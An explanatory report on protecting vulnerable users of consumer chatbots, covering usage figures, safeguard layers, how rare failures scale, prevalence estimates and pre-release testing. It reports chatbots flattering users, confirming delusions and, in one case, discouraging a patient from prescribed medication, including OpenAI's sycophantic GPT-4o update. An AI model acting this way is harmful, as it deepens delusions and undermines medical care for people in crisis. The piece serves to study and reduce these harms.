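# Protecting vulnerable users of mass-market AI products, and how rare harms add up at consumer scale

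## Consumer chatbots, vulnerable users and the kinds of safeguard

A consumer chatbot is a computer program that answers members of the public in ordinary language about almost anything they type or say. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and builds its replies from likely sequences of words. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the assistants Meta has put into its social networks. People use these products for homework, recipes, computer code and letters to the landlord, and many also use them to talk about how they feel.

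Some users of consumer chatbots are children, and some are ill, bereaved or thinking of suicide. A vulnerable user is a person whose age, condition or present circumstances make a given product failure more likely or more damaging for them. A safeguard is any measure in the model, the surrounding software or the company's procedures that is meant to prevent harm to users. The subject is pressing because even a very rare bad reply can reach thousands of people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

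### How many people use chatbots, and how young they are

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total on 29 September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News, so it grew by a third in seven months. Google announced in August that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). Its parent company, Alphabet, repeated that figure with its October results, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

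OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly users, so their totals are not directly comparable. Someone who opened Gemini once in October is included in Google's figure for that month, but someone who used ChatGPT once that month would be missing from OpenAI's figure for most weeks. Adding the totals would also double-count everyone who uses both.

About half of adults in the United States use chatbots, a quarter of all adults use them almost daily, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. These are 2026 figures from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, compiled in *AI Chatbots* (2026) by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology bills for Virginia's legislature.

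The fullest recent figures on children come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 conducted in March 2026. Two thirds (67%) had ever used an AI chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. These figures include children who tried a chatbot only once. Regular use is less common. Pew found in 2025 that 28% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots almost daily. The 58% figure for the youngest group is still striking because Google, for example, lets children under 13 use Gemini only through an account that a parent manages.

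In the survey, 37% of the children who used any kind of AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. They make up roughly a third of all children aged 9 to 17. This use was more common among those who often or sometimes felt lonely (45%) than among those who hardly ever felt lonely (31%), so lonelier children are overrepresented among those who discuss their problems with a chatbot.

### Vulnerability by group and by situation

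A person can be vulnerable by group, meaning that a lasting characteristic raises their risk, or by situation, meaning that a temporary state does. The groups usually listed are minors, people with psychotic illness and isolated older people. Temporary states include fresh grief, a night of suicidal thoughts, and a manic episode, which is days or weeks of abnormally high energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas.

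Each group is listed for a different reason. The parts of the brain that govern impulse control and critical thinking are still developing in minors. JCOTS concludes from this that chatbots may pose higher risks to them, but notes that there is little direct evidence. Psychotic illness can cause delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that an overly agreeable chatbot may reinforce. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media carried coded messages for him. Six weeks into treatment for a first psychotic episode, he had improved little and had begun spending most evenings alone with an AI. As an adult, he would have passed any age check. Isolated older people are listed because isolation is a risk factor for suicide, and because someone who lives alone has fewer people around to notice that a conversation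 has gone wrong.

A list of vulnerable groups is useful because a company can write it in advance, but a person's risk can change. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the industry-backed nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes suicidal risk as a spectrum from a passive wish to be dead to planning and an attempt, with people moving in both directions, sometimes within one conversation.

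A case from London shows how quickly an adult can become vulnerable. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drug or alcohol use had set off a manic episode with psychotic features. During the episode he talked to a chatbot, whose replies appeared to support his delusions and contradict his doctors' advice. An age check would not have flagged him, because he was an adult. When a chatbot endorses a far-fetched idea, most users lose a little time or are slightly embarrassed. The same fault is far more serious when the idea is a delusion and the chatbot contradicts the people treating the user.

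A longer list of vulnerable groups that included psychiatric history would not have helped the woman described in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*. She was a married software developer of 30 who developed paranoid delusions after several stresses had piled up. She had no psychiatric history, did not misuse drugs or alcohol, and had always done well at work. Case reports like these cannot establish that a chatbot caused an illness or how often such things happen, but they do show that a fixed list of groups misses people.

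The list is also too broad. The American Psychological Association, which JCOTS cites, warns that age is not a foolproof marker of maturity and that adolescents may react to the same content in very different ways. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that even among people whom clinicians rate at high risk of suicide, only three or four in a hundred will die that way over the next couple of years. Most members of a vulnerable group are in no danger on most days, so a restriction on the whole group falls mainly on people who did not need it.

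The two definitions require different safeguards. A company can apply safeguards for a group at the account level, because membership lasts. A situation is visible only in what the person writes, so a person or an automated system has to read the conversation with little background. Past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of suicide, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

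### Companion chatbots and chatbots used for company

Lawmakers have often tried to set rules by type of product instead of type of user. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, are well-known examples. Many of the bills that American states considered in 2026 covered only chatbots that companies market as companions.

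The words "or used" are the problem. JCOTS concluded that separating AI companions from chatbots that people use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint". Its best evidence is data on which chatbots people use. In a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 78% named ChatGPT as their preferred companion. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. Estimates can also vary widely with the definition. Pew found that 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI, while Common Sense Media, which asked about "AI companions" in general, found 72%.

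The way people use a chatbot also changes over time. In a six-month interview study that JCOTS describes, participants' exchanges often began with a task and gradually became more intimate, which the researchers call relational drift. Some participants came to depend on the chatbot or grieved over it. No one can tell from a product's label whether this will happen. Chatbots marketed as companions and general chatbots run on the same kind of model and share the features that worry researchers. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

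JCOTS also reports evidence for a good counterargument, that the companion label predicts that a company has taken less care. Researchers presented 15 companion chatbots and 10 general ones with simulated adolescent emergencies, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. The general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companions 22.2% of the time. All ten general chatbots had an explicit policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the fifteen companions.

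Both findings can be true, as a rough calculation shows. If 100 people in crisis wrote to chatbots, the British figure for emotional support would suggest that 95 would use a general chatbot and 5 a marketed companion. At the failure rates in the test, the general chatbots would give at most 19 of them an inappropriate response and the companions about 4. The figures come from different countries and age groups, so only the direction of the result is reliable. Still, a law limited to marketed companions would cover the products with the highest failure rate but miss most of the inappropriate responses.

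### The layers of safeguard, in the order a message meets them

Saltz and Leibowicz group safeguards by whether they are in the model, in the product around it, or in the company's policies and review procedures. Following one message shows the safeguards in more detail. Suppose a 16-year-old girl tells a chatbot late at night that everyone would be better off without her.

Account safeguards apply before the user types anything. The account holds the user's stated age, any link to a parent's account and any limits on content. OpenAI also uses age prediction, which estimates from account behaviour whether a user is under 18. Account settings can change how the chatbot treats a whole class of users, but they cannot help anyone the company has put in the wrong class. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, accounts registered to adults never switched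 to the teen version, even after the testers had said they were 13. People can also use ChatGPT without an account.

A classifier, a program that sorts messages, conversations or accounts into categories such as "possible crisis", then checks her message. Anthropic runs one for suicide and self-harm that puts a crisis banner on the screen. When a prompt looks very likely to concern self-harm, Google's safety filter directs the user to crisis resources, and Gemini does not continue the conversation. A classifier can check every message at any hour, but it cannot reliably recognise a danger that the words only hint at. The girl has not mentioned suicide, but clinicians would hear in her sentence a feeling of being a burden, which they treat as a warning sign.

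The next safeguard is the model itself, which composes the reply. Developers train it on examples of good and bad answers, attack it in tests to find its weak points, and write down how it should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. Training can shape every reply, including replies to messages that no classifier has flagged, but it cannot guarantee that the model will follow the rules each time. OpenAI has found that its safeguards work less well as a conversation gets longer, which is a problem because a person in distress may well talk for hours.

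Some safeguards are in the interface rather than in the chatbot's replies, such as break reminders, notices that the chatbot is not human, and buttons for calling a helpline. These features can interrupt a session and make help easier to reach, but users can ignore them. Clinicians would not regard a telephone number as sufficient for a suicidal patient. They work with the patient to draw up a written safety plan that lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

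Some companies pass the most alarming conversations to human reviewers, who can weigh context that software misreads. But no plausible staff could read more than a small fraction of what a billion people write, and a reviewer may reach a decision only after the user has logged off.

The last resort is to alert a parent, a friend the user has named, or the emergency services. This can bring someone to the user in person, but it cannot be undone, and it does harm if the person contacted is part of the danger. The argument for doing it is that children often keep quiet. In the Common Sense Media survey, 33% of respondents who had seen something from a chatbot that they felt was not OK told a trusted adult, and 53% did not. However, people who fear the police or a forced stay in hospital may stop confiding in anyone. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported users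 at risk of self-harm to the police or connected them directly to a human helper.

An error in an early layer carries through to the later ones. If the girl gave her age as 25 when she signed up, the model answers her under the rules for adults and there is no parent's account to alert, though the classifier may still trigger its banner. The account settings correctly listed the man in his manic week as an adult, so they did not protect him. His protection depended on whether the software could detect from his messages that something was wrong.

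## How small failure rates become large numbers of people

The number of people a chatbot harms in a given period depends on four quantities, which multiply:

people harmed = users × share at risk × failure rate × chance that a failure does harm

Users are the people who used the product in that period. The share at risk is the fraction of them who have some condition, such as suicidal intent. The failure rate is the fraction of those at-risk people who get an answer that is wrong by the product's own standard. The final term is the chance that a wrong answer leaves someone worse off than they would have been without the product.

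In late 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal intent. Suppose it answered 1% of those people badly, which is 12,000 people, and 1% of the bad answers did harm. It would then harm 120 people a week. Both 1% rates are placeholders, and the result depends heavily on them. It would be 12,000 people a week if both were ten times higher and about one if both were ten times lower.

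Companies know some of these terms much better than others. They count their users directly, although an account is not always one person. They estimate the share at risk by running classifiers over what users write, which gives a real but fragile measurement. They measure the failure rate mostly on test conversations chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65% in live use, but did not give the rate before or after. The chance that a failure does harm is a guess, because estimating it would require knowing what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

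The result grows in proportion to each term. If a product's users double and nothing else changes, the number of people harmed doubles too. To keep that number steady, the company would have to halve its failure rate. All the terms must cover the same period. Multiplying a weekly result by 52 does not give the number of people harmed in a year, because many people at risk in one week are still at risk in the next.

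### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figures for the share at risk. It estimates how many weekly users and how many messages showed signs of three conditions. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The column for 1.2 billion users is only illustrative.

| Sign in what the user writes | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users | Share of messages |
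|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society made the same conversion for the first two rows at 800 million users. The figures for 1.2 billion assume that the larger group would show these signs at the same rates as users did in October 2025. The actual rates could be higher or lower, since newer users may differ in age, country and reasons for using a chatbot. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, gave no new rates.

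The rates per message are lower than the rates per user because one such conversation in a week is enough to put a person in the user count, and most of their other messages are about something else. Gizmodo calculated that the message rates meant about nine million messages a week with suicidal signs and 5.4 million with signs of attachment. Both figures imply a total of 18 billion messages a week, or about 22 per user. At that volume, 1.8 million messages a week would show possible psychosis or mania, only about three for each person in that category. The suicide figures cannot be divided in the same way because the message count includes hints of suicidal thinking, while the user count includes only explicit statements of planning or intent.

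OpenAI called these estimates initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. It also warned that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot when cases are this rare. Suppose, for example, that 0.05% of users are in crisis and that a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would then flag about 0.15% of all users, three times the true share. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It gave no margin of error for any of the three estimates.

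The three rows should not be added either, because some users show more than one sign. If no user showed more than one, 0.37% of weekly users would be in at least one category, or about 3 million people at 800 million users. If the categories overlapped completely, the total would be 0.15%, or 1.2 million. These figures also count people who wrote something worrying, whether or not the chatbot had anything to do with it.

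### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers define disempowerment as a person holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could have one of these effects.

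To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. When the researchers checked both steps against a sample, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, and the small model had kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale.

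Agreement within one level is a loose standard when the headline figures count only the top level, because a model could rate every moderate conversation as severe and still meet it. That would inflate the figures, while the filter's errors lower them, since it misses at least a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise count.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe reality distortion potential, a rating that means the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. In one group of these conversations, Claude told users over the course of 30 to 50 or more exchanges that technical glitches and coincidences were proof of a plot against them. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to the user's safety.

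Sharma and colleagues applied these rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, roughly the size of ChatGPT. It would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The calculation assumes that the chatbot has the same mix of users as Claude and a model that makes the same mistakes, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

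The study also has some evidence of what happened to users afterwards. Transcripts showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and immediately regretting it. This is the closest either company has come to measuring the last term of the equation. The researchers think these rates are too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it so. But a false belief does not always harm the person who holds it.

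The averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Conversations with users who seemed more vulnerable were also more likely to have moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Because these failures were more common among the people they could hurt most, using a product's average failure rate in the harm equation gives too low an answer. If a chatbot failed 0.1% of all its users but 2% of those in crisis, the average would understate the harm to people in crisis by a factor of 20. However, the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour from the same transcript, so its errors may account for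 part of the link.

To study the trend over time, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards more personal subjects does not fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or people with personal problems may have made up a larger share of those leaving ratings as the models made fewer obvious mistakes. The sample cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it does not show that the rate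 rose in ordinary use.

### Why the two companies' rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's figure of 1 in 300, or 0.33%, is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users. The same situation can produce very different rates depending on which one a company counts, so these figures do not show that people in crisis are twice as common on Claude.

The share of conversations that mention a crisis can change even when the number of people in crisis stays the same. Suppose a service has 1,000 users and one of them, or 0.1%, is in crisis. If everyone has ten conversations a week and that person mentions the crisis in one of them, 0.01% of conversations mention it. If that person instead has 30 conversations in the week, all about the crisis, the share is about 0.3%.

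The definitions also differ. Anthropic's definition of severe vulnerability includes domestic violence, collapsing finances and other emergencies that are in none of OpenAI's three categories. Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% are even less comparable, although the figures are almost identical. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, however well ChatGPT answered them, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude did something wrong, whether or not the user was ill.

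The overall rate also depends on what people use the product for. Excluding Claude's software conversations, which have very low rates, would raise the 0.076% to as much as 0.13%, without any change in how Claude treated anyone. For the same reason, a company can report a falling rate simply because it gained more programmers as customers.

### Many conversations with the same person

A rate per conversation understates the risk to someone who uses a chatbot regularly. If each conversation has a chance p of failure, and conversations are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 3% over 300 conversations, which is less than one a day for a year, and 26% over 3,000.

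This formula gives every conversation the same risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a more general version in which each query has its own probability of a bad output. The overall risk, meaning the chance of at least one bad output, is one minus the product of the probabilities that each query goes well. In the paper's experiments, the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a bad output.

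Both versions still treat failures as independent, which is doubtful with real users. A chatbot bases each reply on the earlier conversation, so once it has endorsed a delusion, it tends to build on that endorsement. Sharma and colleagues found that most of their groups of conversations with reality distortion potential became more distorted as they went on. The user's state also persists. Someone who is manic one day is probably still manic the next, and may talk to the chatbot for much of the night in between.

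When risk is concentrated in a small group of users, failures affect fewer people but affect each of them more often. Suppose a million people each have 300 conversations a year, and 1 in 10,000 conversations goes wrong. That produces about 30,000 failures a year. If everyone runs the same risk, those failures reach about 29,600 people, nearly all of them only once. Now suppose only 10,000 of the million are at any risk, and 1 in 100 of their conversations goes wrong. The total number of failures and the average rate stay the same, but the failures reach only about 9,500 people, who experience about three each. If a company publishes only the average rate, readers can't tell which of these situations applies.

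Some evidence suggests that use is very uneven. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), relayed a Reuters story on OpenAI's first report about its teenage users. These teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. OpenAI presented this as reassuring, and for a typical teenager it is. But if a product had 10 million teenage users, 2% would be 200,000 people. The figures do not show whether the teenagers in the long sessions are more often in distress, which we would need to know to estimate their risk.

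### When one update reaches everyone

The calculations so far assume that a bad reply to one person is unrelated to a bad reply to another. But very large numbers of people talk to the same model, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. Failures that happen together because they share a cause are called correlated.

The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

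ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit them all. The update raised the failure rate for everyone who used it, including people in crisis, although not all users had the new version during those few days and many who did probably got nothing worse than flattery. At the rate OpenAI estimated six months later, 500 million weekly users would include about 350,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whom a chatbot should be especially careful not to encourage to act on impulse.

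Correlation between failures does not change their average number, but it makes the number vary far more from week to week. Suppose that each of 500 million users independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a given week. About 50,000 people will have one, and the total will almost always be within 1% or so of that. If instead there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of an update that fails everyone, the long-run average is still 50,000 a week, but the number is zero in nearly every week and 500 million in the rare week when such an update occurs. A company can monitor a steady stream of failures and work to reduce it, but if its failures are correlated, many months without any are very little evidence that the next update will be safe.

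One advantage of a common cause is that a single fix also reaches everyone. OpenAI undid the change for all its users in about a day, faster than anyone could correct the habits of thousands of separate advisers.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before its release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users liked the model. User approval was probably also part of the cause, since the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The Claude data are consistent with this, because users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential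 a thumbs up more often than average. A larger trial that asked people whether they liked the model would have missed the fault too.

### Why tests before release miss rare failures

The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was common, but the tests missed it because they did not measure it. Even when testers know what to look for, they can miss a rare failure if they run too few trials.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3 ÷ p trials. For a rate of 1 in a million, they need about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

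Jones and colleagues point out that test sets for language models usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries. Passing all 1,000 queries in a test shows only that a chatbot's failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the rate were just under that for the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal intent each week, the chatbot could be failing about 3,600 of them.

A large company could afford 3 million trials, since a computer can generate the replies. Making the trials informative is harder. The prompts have to resemble what real users write, and they have to vary, because 3 million replies to the same hundred questions would show little about how the model would answer a new one. Someone or something also has to grade the replies. A grading program that wrongly flagged one good reply in every thousand would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and the testers would have to search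 through them for perhaps two or three real failures.

Developers partly avoid this problem by testing on difficult conversations, where failures are common enough to count. These tests are useful for checking whether a new model is better than the last one, but they do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI says the error rates from its difficult tests do not represent average traffic.

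How many bad replies a failure rate of 1 in a million produces depends on which messages it covers. ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week in late 2025. That rate would mean 18,000 bad replies a week across all of those messages, but only nine across the nine million that showed signs of suicidal thinking.

### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

One way to make up for a shortage of trials is to get more information from each one. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a good reply once may produce a bad one on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the share of replies to it that show some unwanted behaviour. A test that records only "no failure" can't distinguish a query with a probability of zero from one with a probability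 of 1 in 1,000. Measuring the probabilities shows which queries came closest to failing.

The researchers then looked at how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. They found that the logarithm of its failure probability tends to shrink towards zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that the worst query in a typical batch of 100 fails 1 time in 10,000, and the worst in a batch of 1,000 fails 1 time in 1,000. As powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. If the pattern holds, the exponent will be −2.25 for 10,000 queries and about −1.7 for 100,000. The worst query in the largest batch would then fail about 1 time in 50, though no query in testing came close to failing that often. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten highest probabilities in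 the test set and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line.

Researchers tested the method on attempts to get dangerous information out of several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries instead of just the worst ones. Underestimating is the more dangerous error because it makes a developer think a model is safer than it is.

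A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is still useful when the alternative is a test that found nothing. The larger doubt is whether the method would work for vulnerable users. The experiments used artificial requests for dangerous information and multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. None involved a long conversation with someone in distress. The researchers also checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, while a consumer chatbot may get millions of times as many. The method also relies on queries after release being similar to the test queries, so it cannot account for new ways of using the product.

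OpenAI has tried to make the test queries more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes taking real conversations that users had with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. The researchers can then estimate how often each kind of bad reply will occur after release, and look for kinds that nobody expected. In a study of GPT-5.4, when the rate of a category of bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in live use, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

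A method like this works well for a broad change such as the one in April 2025, if somebody grades the replies for sycophancy. It has two weaknesses for the harms discussed here. The user was responding to the old model, so the simulation cannot show how a person would have reacted to the new one over the following hour. The method also still needs large samples. If a failure happens once in a million conversations, a replay of 100,000 will probably contain none.

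Developers can also search deliberately for rare failures, so that they can study them before users encounter them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for doing this. It measures how efficiently each method produces realistic examples of a given unwanted behaviour, and how well those examples cover the different forms the behaviour takes. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which generates replies until enough bad ones turn up by chance and then trains a copy of the model to produce more like them. For a failure that occurs once in a million replies, collecting the first hundred examples that way would take about 100 million replies.

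## Telling distress among users from harm caused by the product

OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week wrote to ChatGPT with signs of suicidal intent. This is an estimate of how many users were in distress, not of how many the product failed or harmed. Public debate often confuses four things that need separate evidence. Distress is present in a conversation when the user shows signs of it, whatever the chatbot replies. A response is poor when it breaks the product's own standard. The product contributes to harm when it plays some part in leaving a person worse off. Harm is counterfactual when the same person would not have suffered it without the product.

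A London man's distress while using ChatGPT does not by itself show that the chatbot harmed him, because his manic episode followed heavy drug use. In the transcript that Shah and Morrin read, he was plainly distressed, at one point asking whether he had created a parallel universe. Several of ChatGPT's replies were poor. When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually comes with a loss of insight and that his checking in was a strength. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed. Some of its advice was sensible, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

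The patient refused olanzapine and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him, which is some evidence that the chatbot contributed to harm. It is much less clear whether he would have avoided any harm without it. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, which the psychiatrists consider the more likely cause of the episode, and they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He might have refused the olanzapine anyway. He refused it again some weeks later, after his care team had restricted his use of ChatGPT, and recovered without the drug.

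Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that someone can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people even when every reply looks acceptable. They also warn that a transcript is a poor guide to a person's mental state, because people in very different states can write much the same thing, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

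Clinicians do not always agree on which responses are poor. When OpenAI had experts rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A reported failure rate therefore depends partly on who grades the responses.

### Comparing chatbot figures with the general population

ChatGPT's users would include people in distress even if the product had no effect on anyone's mental health. One check is to compare OpenAI's figures with the base rates of the same conditions in the population. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 5.0% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, 1.4% had made a plan and 0.6% had attempted it. In England's 2014 Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, the estimate for psychotic disorder in the past year was under 1% of adults.

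OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent is about a tenth of the American figure for making a plan. Its 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania is also well below the English figure. But OpenAI counted people over a week, while the surveys asked about a whole year, so its figures would be lower even if users were no healthier than anyone else.

A rough calculation shows how much the period matters. Suppose 1.4% of users plan suicide at some point in a year. If each does so for one week, about 0.03% of users are planning suicide in any given week. If each does so all year, the weekly share is 1.4%. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% would fit an average of five or six weeks each, but only if everyone planning suicide told ChatGPT every week and the classifier made no mistakes. If only one in five told it, the true weekly share would be 0.75%, which would require an average of about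 28 weeks. That would suggest users were more troubled than the general public, or that false alarms had inflated the count.

Nobody knows how many people in distress tell a chatbot about it. Some will tell it what they would never say to a government interviewer, while others use it only for spreadsheets. A survey asks everyone in the sample the same question, but a chatbot company sees only what users volunteer. The surveys also covered only adults in one country, while ChatGPT has users of many ages all over the world. People also choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who are lonely or in distress may be more likely to confide in one. A high rate of distress among users could therefore mean that troubled people seek out chatbots, even if chatbots cause no distress.

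Base rates also can't rule out harm from the product. Suppose ChatGPT caused a psychotic episode in 1 in every 100,000 weekly users. With 800 million users, that would be 8,000 people. This would be a very serious harm, but it would raise the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by only 0.001 percentage points. OpenAI's measurement is far too imprecise to detect a change that small.

Base rates help show how often a suicide would follow chatbot use by coincidence. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 1,400 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each week. Many people who use ChatGPT will therefore die by suicide soon after using it, whether or not it played a part. To show that it played a part in a particular death, investigators need to know what the chatbot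 wrote and how the person reacted.

### How a chatbot could make someone worse

Researchers have described the route from sycophancy to delusion in more detail than any other. A person mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the person returns more confident, with a bolder version that the chatbot also supports. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with an imaginary user who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence.

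As a simplified example, suppose a man thinks the odds that his neighbours are spying on him are 1 to 99, or 1%. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to support the idea if it is true than if it is false, so each supportive reply doubles his odds. After ten such replies the odds are 1,024 to 99, and he is about 91% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him either way, its replies were no evidence that he was right, and he should still be at 1%.

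In the simulations, even a perfectly rational user could spiral like this. Preventing the chatbot from making false claims and warning the user that it might be sycophantic have both been proposed as remedies, but neither removed the danger. A chatbot that tells only the truth can still select the truths that favour the user's idea. The simulations show that such a spiral is possible, but not how often it happens to real people.

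The same patterns appear in real conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' in 77.9% of a checked sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

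All 19 people had come forward because something had gone wrong, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people who came to no harm received just as much flattery. Most of the logs also came from GPT-4o, but newer chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots by having them continue conversations from various points in the transcripts of 18 people who reported such spirals. Like any test on transcripts, this measures poor responses but not harm to users, because no user receives the responses.

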